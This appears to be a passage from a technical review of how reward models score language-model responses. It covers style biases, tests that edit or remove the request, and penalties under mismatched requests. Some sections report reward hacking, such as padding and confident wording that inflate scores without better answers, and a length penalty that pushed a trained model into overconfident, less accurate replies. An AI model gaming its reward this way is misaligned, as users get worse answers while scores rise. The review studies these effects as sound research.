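| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average of nearly 40 models, but it did worse than chance when style favoured the wrong answer. In these cases, its accuracy in mathematics and code was about 30%. The style-only scorer would get 0%, so substance still affects Skywork's scores to some extent. SOLAR is more accurate when the right answer is the plainer one, so a preference for long, formatted answers is common but not universal. These results are from 2024, and newer models may do better.

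RM-Bench mainly measures whether a reward model's knowledge outweighs style in its scores. It provides little evidence about whether the model uses the request, because it compares all the versions of an answer under one request. A reward model could also mark down the claim about entanglement without seeing the request, since the claim is false on its own.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, extended the method to five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they used 100 requests and had a language model rewrite a response to increase the feature. Because rewriting can introduce other changes, such as smoother grammar, they had the language model rewrite the new version to undo the increase, then compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

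On average, four reward models scored the version with lists higher in 89.5% of cases and the longer version higher in 60.1%. The figure for length is surprisingly low given the correlations above, perhaps because the extra words added little. But these edits don't keep the content exactly the same. In the paper's example of a length edit, the longer version of a short sentence about the benefits of exercise also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol.

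Researchers can also let a language model suggest which features to edit. In He, Wu and colleagues' *RewardExplainer* (2026), a trained language model proposes a reason why one of two responses scored higher. A second language model then adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. Across three reward models, both edits moved the score in the predicted direction in 38 to 48% of cases. If each edit raised or lowered the score at random, both would succeed about 25% of the time. The explanations are therefore better than chance, but more than half fail this test, so a list of features found this way is tentative.

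He and colleagues identified six patterns that could inflate the scores of one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, without improving the answer. Most of them, such as padding, polished language and confident wording ("you should expect" instead of "you can expect"), can be detected from the response alone. Detecting another pattern, the repetition of details that the user has provided, requires the request, although the model might simply reward any answer that opens with a summary of the situation. If it does compare the two texts, it would be using the request badly. The model also tended to give higher scores to answers that get straight to the point, which seems to conflict with its higher scores for padding. The effect of length may therefore vary between requests, but He and colleagues kept the request fixed in their edits and didn't test this.

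Even a short irrelevant phrase can have a large effect. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that compares two answers at once, using answers from a legal advice forum, and placed phrases such as "I am a woman." in front of otherwise unchanged answers. The model preferred an answer with that phrase to the identical answer without it about 99% of the time, and to the same answer beginning "I am a man." about 90% of the time. When only the worse of two different answers began with "I am a woman.", the model's accuracy fell from about 79% to 61%.

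*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives a similar example with reassuring and cautionary phrases. A reward model ranked two answers to the question of when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, and placed August 2, 1776 above July 4. It reversed this order when the August answer ended with a warning that it might be misleading and the July answer with a statement that it was helpful and safe. This test is harder to interpret than the one with identity phrases, because a warning that an answer is misleading would be relevant if it were true.

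All these edits change the response and keep the request fixed. They show that a feature affects the score, which correlations can't do, but they don't show whether a different request would reduce or reverse the effect.

### Raters like some of these features too

People also tend to prefer longer and better formatted answers, so a reward model with the same tendency may only be reflecting their preferences accurately. In the HH-RLHF data that Zhao and colleagues used, the preferred response was the longer one in 58% of test pairs. Their reported accuracies imply that their two ordinary reward models chose the longer response about 65% and 69% of the time, so the models seem to exaggerate the human preference for length.

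However, a model can choose the longer response more often than people do without exaggerating their preference for length. Suppose that raters choose the longer answer 58% of the time and that nothing else about a pair predicts their choice. A model that has learned this exactly scores the longer answer higher by log(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32 points. It therefore ranks the longer answer first in every pair, because the ranking depends only on which score is higher. Comparing people's and models' choices on the same pairs is therefore more informative than comparing how often they choose the longer answer.

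Bharadwaj and colleagues compared human preferences with those of a reward model on their edited pairs. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with the human preference and +0.36 with the model's. Since the signs differ, the model's preferences can't simply be a more consistent version of these raters' preferences.

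The average hides large differences between features:

- **Lists:** The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. People liked lists about as much as the models did.
- **Jargon and vagueness:** The disagreement was over 50%, and the models chose the edited version much more often than people did.
- **Flattery:** The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but still disagreed with them on about 40% of pairs. Generative judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

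The defence that reward models share human tastes is strong for lists but weak for jargon and vagueness. The flattery result shows that models and people can favour a feature at similar overall rates and still disagree about which particular answers are better.

The training data partly explain these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators preferred the response with lists in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response had them. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. A small imbalance in the data seems to have become a considerably stronger preference in the models, although the people who judged the edited pairs may also have had different tastes from the original annotators. With only 100 pairs per feature, differences of a few percentage points don't mean much.

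Even a perfect match with average human taste would not show that a reward model uses the request. People may like lists in general but not in a letter of condolence, and jargon may suit a specialist's question better than a beginner's. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare each pair of responses under only one request, so their results can't distinguish a model that overrates jargon everywhere from one that doesn't adjust its scores for who is asking.

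### What happens when developers remove one feature

If length has too much influence on the score, an obvious remedy is to deduct points for it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can lead a language model to exploit another feature instead. They trained a small Llama model with a recent Skywork reward model and deducted up to 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the largest penalty.

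| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made responses shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate, although its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam didn't change. Flattery didn't increase significantly either, even though responses that sided with a user who was at fault were about 125 characters shorter than others in a separate analysis of 14,375 responses to personal dilemmas. Two features can therefore be correlated without the model replacing one with the other during training.

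Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty shifted optimization pressure from length to confidence. Because the penalty only subtracted a number from the score, it changed the easiest way for the language model to get a high total without making the reward model itself value confidence more. Another possibility is that shorter answers cause the damage directly, by leaving less room for caveats or for recalling the relevant facts. The experiment shows convincingly that the penalty had harmful side effects, but the reason is less clear.

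These side effects are hard to detect by testing the reward model alone. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure computed on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. In their proof, the same correction to the same reward model, tested on the same responses, succeeds or fails depending only on which language model training starts from. They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out substitution.

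They also tested a published correction that estimates how much length contributes to each score and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to all requests were pooled. But among responses to the same request, the four strongest models now had negative correlations, and three of these were larger in size than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models had positive correlations after the correction, and those of the four strongest were larger than before.

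A pooled correction for length can introduce a preference for short answers. Suppose one request gets answers of 20 and 40 tokens, both scored 1, and another gets answers of 200 and 220 tokens, both scored 3. Length makes no difference between answers to the same request, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by about 0.011 points per token. This slope comes entirely from the difference between the two requests, but subtracting the line removes it as if it were a preference for long answers. The longer answer to each request then scores 0.22 points below the shorter one.

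This kind of error can change which response best-of-N selection picks. For one reward model, the correction reduced the accuracy of the selected GSM8K answers by 3.6 points. The opposite results on general requests and mathematics problems suggest that no single length adjustment suits both. They don't show whether the reward models themselves detect when a user wants a short answer, because the two datasets differ in their responses as well as their requests.

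## Scoring responses with the request removed

Editing a response shows which of its features affect the score, but deleting the request is a more direct test of how much the score depends on it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics problems in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, and found that reward models ranked solutions in much the same order when the question was removed.

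Xu and colleagues tested one outcome reward model and three process reward models, none of which were trained on human preferences. For the process models, they used the score of the last step. Two of the process models are from the Skywork series and have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The third process model and the outcome model are versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The problems came from five datasets, ranging from school word problems in GSM8K to competition problems in OlympiadBench.

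Xu and colleagues changed the input in six ways. They deleted the question, replaced it with one from another problem, or replaced only its numbers with random ones. They also deleted parts of the solution, removing the first half of the steps, the second half, or everything in the solution except the final answer.

They first measured how far each change moved the score, using 32 solutions per question and the smaller Skywork model. Deleting the question generally moved scores the least, and deleting all the steps moved them the most. Among the changes to the question, replacing it with a different one had a moderate effect, and changing the numbers in the original question had the largest, especially on GSM8K.

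Xu and colleagues call these score changes errors, but a good reward model should produce some of them. If a correct solution scores 0.95 and the numbers in the question then change, the solution no longer answers the question and its score should fall to nearly 0. The large "error" from new numbers is therefore a sign that the model uses the question.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether the ranking changed, using 4 to 32 solutions per problem from MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Deleting the question preserved the ranking better than any other edit they compared, regardless of the number of solutions. Deleting the first half of the steps changed it much more.

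### How much of the gain from selection survives

The best-of-N sampling results are the most informative because they show whether the highest-scoring solution is correct. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on four of the datasets.

| Language model | Reward model | N | No selection | Own question | Question deleted | Another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
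| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama outcome model | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama process model | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

In the first row, using the reward model instead of picking solutions at random raises the score by only 2.1 points, so even losing the whole benefit would be a small drop. Deleting the question lowers the score by 0.4 points, which Xu and colleagues describe as relatively minor. Deleting the second half of every solution lowers it by 1.9 points, about 90% of the benefit.

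The share of the gain that remains without the question is a more useful measure. The first reward model still improves accuracy by 1.7 points, about 80% of the original gain. The Llama outcome model improves it by 7.4 points instead of 10.4, or about 70%. The shares for the other two rows are 93% and 77%.

The figures for the Qwen model are rough because ratios of small gains are noisy. With the smaller Skywork model, the surviving share is 50% for 4 samples, 89% for 8 and 81% for 16. On MATH500, deleting the question raised accuracy at all three sample sizes, once by 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500. The Llama results are probably more reliable because the outcome model's gains are several times larger. The surviving share there is 71% with both 4 and 8 samples.

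In the Llama results with the outcome model and 8 samples, accuracy is about the same without the question (32.2%) as without the first half of the reasoning steps (32.2%) or the second half (32.6%). These results also don't support the claim that the question matters less than the reasoning steps.

### A worked solution restates its problem

The main objection to Xu and colleagues' interpretation is that deleting the question leaves most of its content in place. Responses often reveal their requests, and worked solutions do so more than most. Suppose a problem says that a tank holds 240 litres and drains at 8 litres a minute, and asks how long it takes to become half empty. Here are three possible solutions:

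- Half of 240 is 120, and 120 / 8 = 15 minutes.
- Half of 240 is 120, and 120 / 8 = 16 minutes.
- 240 / 8 = 30 minutes.

A judge who hasn't seen the question can work out most of it from the first solution, and can reject the second because the division is wrong. The judge needs the question only to reject the third, which correctly calculates how long the tank takes to empty completely but doesn't answer what was asked. If most wrong solutions contain visible errors like the one in the second, even a reward model that always interprets the problem correctly would lose little accuracy when the question is missing.

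The results with another problem's question show that the models do use the question when it is there. Both Llama models lose their entire gain when given the wrong question, and the larger Skywork model loses about 90% of it. A scorer that ignored the question would pick the same solution whichever question it was given, so its accuracy would be the same in the last three columns of the table.

A perfect reward model would also behave roughly this way. Under the wrong question, every candidate solution is wrong, so all of them should score close to 0 and the choice between them should be close to random. The smaller Skywork model is less reassuring because it keeps about half of its gain under the wrong question, which suggests that it partly rewards solutions for being coherent regardless of the question.

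(The Llama models score slightly below the "no selection" figure under the wrong question, but this may not mean that they choose worse than chance. Xu and colleagues sampled the candidates with some randomness and don't state whether they did the same for the baseline.)

Changing the numbers in the problem comes closer to testing conditional ranking, because the topic stays the same while the correct answer changes. However, Xu and colleagues report only how much the scores changed, and only for the smallest reward model. A reversal test would also need a solution to the altered problem, to see whether it then scores higher than the solution to the original one.

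Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it follows from the question, and that the role of "explicit problem comprehension" is overstated. The first claim is partly right, since coherence alone is enough for most of the gain from selection. But the experiments don't show that understanding the question plays a small role when the question is available. Changing the numbers in the question leaves a coherent solution that no longer fits it, and this moved the scores more than any other change to the question. Xu and colleagues also write that consistency between question and solution is crucial, which fits their data better than their stronger conclusion.

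It is unclear how far these results apply to chat. A solution to a problem about a draining tank has to use the numbers in the question, but it is often impossible to tell from a chat response alone that it ignored an instruction. Removing the request could therefore make scores for chat responses less accurate than scores for math solutions.

Reward models trained on preferences also seem to rely on different parts of the response. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that reward models trained on responses cut to 40 or 50% of their length were about as accurate on UltraFeedback as models trained on full responses. But in Xu and colleagues' experiments, cutting solutions in half usually hurt performance considerably, partly because their reward models had not trained on shortened solutions and partly because the end of a solution contains the answer.

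### The hypothesis-only baseline

Another approach is to train a model that never sees the context. Researchers developed this test for natural language inference, where a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" follows from this. Another hypothesis, that the woman is selling the sticks to provide for her family, may or may not be true, so its label is "neutral". Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and their habits left clues to the labels. Adding a motive is an easy way to write a neutral hypothesis, so a classifier could learn to associate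 motives with that label.

A hypothesis-only baseline is a classifier trained with the premises removed. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied it to ten datasets and recommended that future dataset reports include it. On SNLI, a widely used dataset, *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023) reports 88.3% accuracy for a small model given both sentences and 69.4% for one given only the hypothesis. Guessing among the three labels would get about 33%, so the second model's gain over guessing was roughly two thirds of the first's.

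Datasets written by language models have the same weakness. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers trained on such data did much better on data from other language models than on SNLI. Different models may therefore leave similar clues to the label. This matters for preference datasets because language models write many of the responses in them.

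A successful baseline of this kind doesn't show that a model with access to the context ignores it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took examples that a baseline without the context had labelled correctly, and edited the context so that a different label became right. This is effectively a reversal test. Models trained on both the context and the hypothesis still used the context, even when the hypothesis strongly suggested the old label.

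*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) tested the same idea on more tasks and datasets and found more mixed results, with models sometimes relying on the shortcut. So even if a response-only model did very well on preference data, researchers would still have to test separately whether the full reward model uses the request.

### Response-only baselines for preferences

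Nobody seems to have published the equivalent experiment for chat, which would be to train the same reward model with and without requests on a standard dataset such as HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. It is therefore unknown how close a response-only model would come to a full one, and the available evidence is indirect.

*Poolwise* comes closest to scoring responses with the request removed. It trained four kinds of small predictor to estimate a reward model's score from the response alone, using numerical summaries of the response's meaning and some features of its text. The predictors explained between 7% and 35% of the variation in scores.

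This is less than one might expect if scores depended mainly on the response, but it is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because a summary of a response leaves out a great deal, such as whether a calculation is right. A full language model reading the response would probably predict the score better, so the remaining 65 to 93% can't all be attributed to the request. The predictors also estimated scores for responses to many different requests, not which of two responses to the same request would score higher.

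Simple features don't seem to predict human preferences well either. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen and rejected responses were both usually close in meaning to the request, and neither this similarity nor length separated them well. Sentiment and politeness also had limited influence. A model that sees only the response would have to combine many weak clues or judge the substance of the response, as it can when the response contains a false statement or broken code.

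*Poolwise* also ran a partial removal test on conversations with several turns. When seventeen models scored the final response with only the last user message in view, its score moved by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations. This is a large change, so earlier turns clearly affect the scores, though not necessarily the order of two competing responses. (Scores also still clustered by the original request when a neutral instruction replaced it, presumably because the responses carry information about their requests.)

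### Preference training that overlooks the image

Researchers have run the missing experiment on models that take both images and text, removing the image. An early example is *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which studied direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss to fit an implicit reward, which depends on how much more likely training has made a response. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 pairs, once with the images and once without. The two versions did about equally well on MMHalBench, a set of questions about images, and the one trained without images may have been slightly better.

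Wang and colleagues call this the "unconditional preference" problem. But their result has the same weakness as the first row of the best-of-N table. Ordinary DPO raised the model's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 on a scale from 0 to 6, so there was little improvement to lose by removing the images.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *The Devil Is in the Details*, because they trained actual reward models with much higher accuracy. They removed the images during training, testing, or both, but kept the questions and answers. The table shows percent accuracy on test pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs.

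| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Reward models that never saw an image were on average only 1.2 points less accurate than those that did, even though the tasks involve describing images and answering questions about them. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the text-only models kept about 97% of the advantage over it. Both that share and the total advantage are large, unlike in the mathematics experiments.

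The POVID figures follow from how the dataset was built. Its losing answers are correct answers with false details inserted, and these details often have nothing to do with the question. A model can learn to spot such insertions without knowing what the image shows. Answer length explains little of the overall result, since the text-only models remained accurate on test pairs chosen to balance length.

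Li and colleagues then tested each model on the other two datasets. The average accuracy of the models trained with images fell from 91.4% to 68.1%, and in one case a model trained on POVID did worse than chance. To find out whether these models were relying on the text, Li and colleagues divided each new test set into pairs that a text-only model got right and pairs that it got wrong. On average, the models trained with images were 39.5 points more accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got right.

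This goes further than a hypothesis-only baseline because it examines the models that had access to the full input. But the 39.5 points probably overstate their reliance on text, because some pairs are hard for any model, with or without images, and the two models in each comparison started from the same weights and learned from the same data. Still, Li and colleagues raised average accuracy on other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% by giving more weight in training to examples where a text-only model failed, which suggests the ordinary models had made too little use of the images.

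The problem also occurs with video. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined a dataset in which people choose the better of two descriptions of someone's emotions. A simple statistical model received only the lengths of the descriptions and the identities of the language models that wrote them. It predicted the choices about as well as large fine-tuned models, including one that received the video and its audio. A high score on this dataset is therefore no evidence that a model used the video. The labels aren't necessarily superficial, though, because people may well have preferred some of the language models for their more accurate descriptions.

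Images may be unusually hard for models to use. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn text-only shortcuts first because details are harder to extract from an image than from text. A written request is text, like the response, and language models have far more practice relating the two. The experiments show that preference training can produce high accuracy with little use of the context, but the effect may well be weaker for written requests.

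Wang and colleagues' remedy was to add training pairs in which only the image differs. With $m_w$ as the original image, $m_l$ as a worse one, $q$ as the question and $y_w$ as the preferred response, the extra loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(m_w, q, y_w) - r(m_l, q, y_w)\big).$$

The response is the same on both sides of this loss, so anything that depends only on the response cancels out, whereas in the ordinary loss anything that depends only on the request does. The model can therefore reduce this loss only by using the image. The full method, which also includes a term that keeps the preferred response likely, raised the MMHalBench score to 2.96, compared with 2.36 without the image pairs.

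The choice of worse image mattered considerably. On Object HalBench, which checks whether responses mention objects that aren't in the picture, 44.3% of responses did so after ordinary DPO. This fell to 27.0% when the worse image was a small crop of the original, but only to 40.7% when it was a random unrelated image, about the same as with no image pairs (40.3%). Random images did help on MMHalBench, where the score was 2.81. Wang and colleagues think unrelated images are too easy to tell apart from the right one, so a model can reject them by checking that the response roughly fits the picture, without learning which details the picture supports.

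## Scoring responses under the wrong request

Swapping the request for another, unlike removing it, gives the reward model a mismatch it could penalize. Two studies have tried this swap with chat responses, and their results seem to conflict. One found that preferences between responses hardly changed, while the other found that scores fell steeply.

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that did well on common benchmarks. They took pairs of responses from two of its training datasets and calculated the gap between the two rewards, first under the pair's own request and then under random requests from the same dataset. The new gaps were centred near the original ones. They conclude that the gap depends mostly on the responses, which they consider a serious flaw.

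*Poolwise* rescored each response in the validation part of HelpSteer2, which has 519 requests with two responses each, under four random requests from the same set. Across seven reward models, the average score fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations of the model's scores under the original requests. Between 88 and 99% of responses scored higher under the true request than under all four wrong ones, compared with 20% by chance.

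Larger reward models and generative judges also give responses lower scores under the wrong request. On HelpSteer, an older dataset, scores fell by 2.0 to 3.8 standard deviations for three reward models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, and by 2.1 to 2.9 for three judges with open weights.

### A shared penalty cancels in the reward gap

Both results can be true, because a penalty that lowers both responses' scores equally leaves the reward gap unchanged. The table shows a hypothetical pair of responses, with scores in standard deviations.

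| Request | Better response | Weaker response | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own request | 1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Wrong request, both lose 3.2 | −2.2 | −3.2 | +1.0 |
| Wrong request, they lose 3.6 and 2.8 | −2.6 | −2.8 | +0.2 |

The average penalty is 3.2 in both of the lower rows, so a test of score levels can't distinguish them. But the preference for the better response stays the same when both responses lose equal amounts, and it almost disappears when the better response loses more. If the better response lost over 1 point more than the weaker one, the weaker one would score higher.

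Real penalties are large compared with ordinary reward gaps. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter V2, one of the seven models, 53% of the variance in scores lies between requests and 47% between responses to the same request. The typical gap between two responses is therefore about √(2 × 0.47), or 0.97 standard deviations, while the average penalty is 3.2 standard deviations. If one response's penalty were about 30% larger than the other's, the difference could erase a typical gap. A preference can survive a swap only if the two penalties are nearly equal or the original gap is unusually large.

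*Poolwise* also has evidence on whether the penalties are equal, though the researchers collected it for another purpose. They used a slope to measure how closely the scores of responses to the same request follow human ratings. A slope of 0.39 means a response people rated one standard deviation higher scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on average. These are the slopes for the six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer, where each of 378 requests has four responses.

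| Reward model | Own request | Neutral instruction | Random wrong requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 8B | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| URM 8B | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| DPA 7B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Under wrong requests the slope falls for every model. For three models it becomes negative, so the responses that people liked more tend to score lower. On HelpSteer2 the slopes also fall for all six models, from 0.27–0.53 to 0.06–0.23, but stay positive. The penalties therefore don't cancel completely, because highly rated responses seem to lose more than poorly rated ones. This may be because a good answer is specific to its request, while a vague one would suit many requests almost equally well. *Poolwise* doesn't test this explanation.

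So the cancellation shows how the two findings could fit together, but preferences in *Poolwise* seem to change more than Mao and colleagues' result would suggest. There are several possible reasons:

- **Different models.** QRM-Llama3-8B is not among the models in *Poolwise*, and those models differ considerably from one another. Tulu has the smallest penalty, and its slope on HelpSteer2 fell only from 0.30 to 0.23, so Mao and colleagues' description fits it fairly well. It fits the Skywork Llama model badly, since that slope fell from 0.46 to 0.06.
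- **Different data.** Mao and colleagues used pairs from the model's own training data. If the model had memorized which response won, the gap might persist under any request.
- **Different quantities.** The slope covers only the part of the gap that follows human ratings. A gap that comes from length or formatting could survive the swap and keep the whole gap close to its original size.
- **Averaging.** Suppose a gap of +1 becomes +3 under half of the random requests and −1 under the other half. The average is still +1, even though the preference has reversed half the time. Mao and colleagues plot the spread of the gaps as well as the average, but don't report how often the preference reversed.

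Running both measurements on the same models and responses would settle much of this. But neither study asked people to judge the responses under the new requests, so the results would not show which preferences should have reversed or whether the models were right.

### What the penalty responds to

A response's score could fall under another request for reasons other than relevance, such as the new request being longer or merely worded differently. *Poolwise* therefore repeated the swap on HelpSteer2 with several kinds of replacement request. The first four columns of numbers show the average fall in the score, and the last shows the average size of the change in either direction, all in standard deviations.

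| Reward model | Random request | Similar length | Closest in meaning | Related task | Same request reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 8B | 3.16 | 3.14 | 3.04 | 2.16 | 0.18 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 3.60 | 3.62 | 3.31 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.16 | 1.90 | 0.17 |
| URM 8B | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.12 | 2.16 | 0.20 |
| DPA 7B | 3.37 | 3.35 | 2.93 | 1.77 | 0.12 |
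| Skywork V2 0.6B | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.66 | 1.75 | 0.19 |

The length of the request has almost no effect. Replacements within 10% of the original's word count led to practically the same penalties as random requests.

Rewording the request has little effect either. A language model wrote three rewordings of each request, and these changed the scores by 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations, much less than any of the mismatched requests did. A second language model judged that 90% of the rewordings preserved the task. The penalty therefore seems to depend on what the request asks for, not how it is worded.

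Choosing the wrong request that was closest in meaning to the original reduced the penalty only slightly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the closest of about 500 varied requests may still be about something quite different. The related tasks are a harder test because a language model wrote three new requests for each original, on a related subject but asking for something else. Scores still fell by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations, and 94 to 97% of responses scored highest under their true request, compared with 25% by chance.

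For six of the models, the penalty for related tasks was about 50% to 70% of the penalty for random requests, so the penalty depends on how badly the response fits the request. Tulu is the exception, with nearly the same penalty for both.

*Poolwise* also tried random replacements in its fixed-reply test, which checks for terms that depend only on the request. The original request came first in 19 to 21% of cases, about the 20% expected by chance. This result was almost guaranteed, because the original and its four replacements all come from the same set of requests, and with a fixed reply none of them should come first more often than the others.

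The fixed reply is more informative for the related tasks because a language model wrote them, while real users wrote most of the original requests. Only Skywork Llama and DPA often favoured the original request in that test, so part of their penalty for related tasks probably comes from the request alone.

*Poolwise* also fitted a statistical model to all the scores to separate the effects of the response, the request and the match between them. The match had the largest effect, 4 to 18 times that of the response. When the request was wrong, switching to another wrong request changed the score about as much as switching to another response. The score of an off-topic response is therefore a poor measure of its quality unless the request stays the same.

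### One neutral instruction for every response

In a removal test for chat, *Poolwise* also replaced every request with the same neutral instruction, such as "Please respond." On HelpSteer, the preference slopes in the second table fell from between 0.34 and 0.54 to between −0.19 and 0.21. The reward models therefore needed the real request to rank responses as people did, at least on this dataset, but in mathematics most of the gain from selecting solutions remained without the question.

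The comparison has a weakness, because the neutral instruction seems to do more than remove information. Missing information should weaken a preference but not reverse it, yet three of the slopes are negative. The slopes are also close to those under random wrong requests. A detailed answer about tax law is an odd reply to "Please respond.", so the models may treat the neutral instruction as another wrong request. *Poolwise* acknowledges that the instruction may be unlike the models' usual inputs.

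The neutral instruction also made the models agree less with people about which requests had received better answers. On HelpSteer, the correlation between the models' average score for each request and people's average rating was 0.40 to 0.58 with the real requests and −0.03 to 0.15 with the neutral instruction.

The test also included two closed generative judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each judge's score for a response was the average of ten ratings. *Poolwise* reports the share of the variation in these scores that lies between requests rather than between responses to the same request. For Sonnet on HelpSteer, the share was 60% with the real requests and 61% with the neutral instruction. The other changes were also small, at most about 6 percentage points.

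The variation between requests can stay about the same while the preferences within each request change completely, so this result doesn't show that the judges ignore the request. Skywork's V2 8B model also had similar shares in the two conditions, 56% and 61%, but its slope fell from 0.39 to −0.02. *Poolwise* reports no scores from the closed judges under wrong requests, so we can't tell from it how strongly they penalize a mismatch.

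### Most of the penalty can depend on one marker

Chat models read their input in a fixed format, with markers that show where each turn begins and ends. Five of the six larger reward models expect a marker after the response. Leaving out that marker removed much of the penalty for a random wrong request.

| Reward model | Penalty with end marker | Penalty without it |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 8B | 3.16 | 0.51 |
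| Skywork Llama 8B | 3.60 | 2.22 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 1.09 | 0.52 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 3.64 | 0.68 |
| URM 8B | 3.25 | 0.28 |
| Skywork V2 0.6B | 2.77 | 0.10 |

Leaving out the marker at the start of the text had almost no effect, changing the penalty by at most 0.12.

The likely reason is that the score comes from the last token, which in training is the end marker. The network has probably learned to combine information at that marker about how well the response matches the request. Without the marker, the score comes from the last token of the response, where the network wasn't trained to combine this information.

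The marker is part of the models' normal input, so this doesn't make the penalty an artefact. But it does make swap tests easy to get wrong. Without the marker, relevance would appear to have almost no effect on the smallest Skywork model's scores, although in normal use the model strongly favours the right request. A developer who left out the marker might not notice, because for most of the models the scores varied between requests about as much without it as with it.

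### Ratings, choices and the size of the penalty

Released reward models differ in too many ways to show what causes the penalty, so *Poolwise* trained its own from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. It used the same 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs for all of them but varied the training target. Each number is an average over five training runs, and the penalty is again measured with random wrong requests.

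| Training target | Penalty, 0.6B | Penalty, 1.7B | Accuracy on held-out pairs, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of each response | 2.51 | 2.75 | 74% |
| Ratings, with pair averages shuffled between requests | 2.20 | 2.91 | 76% |
| Difference between the two ratings | 2.30 | 2.38 | 77% |
| Preferred response, with a larger lead required for a larger rating difference | 2.34 | 2.60 | 75% |
| Preferred response only (ordinary Bradley-Terry training) | 1.88 | 2.00 | 75% |
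| 1 for the preferred response, 0 for the other | 0.71 | 1.95 | 75% |

A model that predicts ratings has to get their level right, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't require, but this difference doesn't seem to be the main reason for the larger penalties. Penalties were also larger than with Bradley-Terry training for models trained only on the difference between two ratings, which had no information about the level, and for models trained with shuffled averages, which had misleading information about it.

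The pattern better matches whether the target includes how much the responses differ in quality. At both model sizes, the four targets that include this difference produced larger penalties than the two that record only which response won. A possible explanation, which *Poolwise* doesn't test, is that the size of the difference indicates when a response has failed badly, and misunderstanding the request is one way to fail badly.

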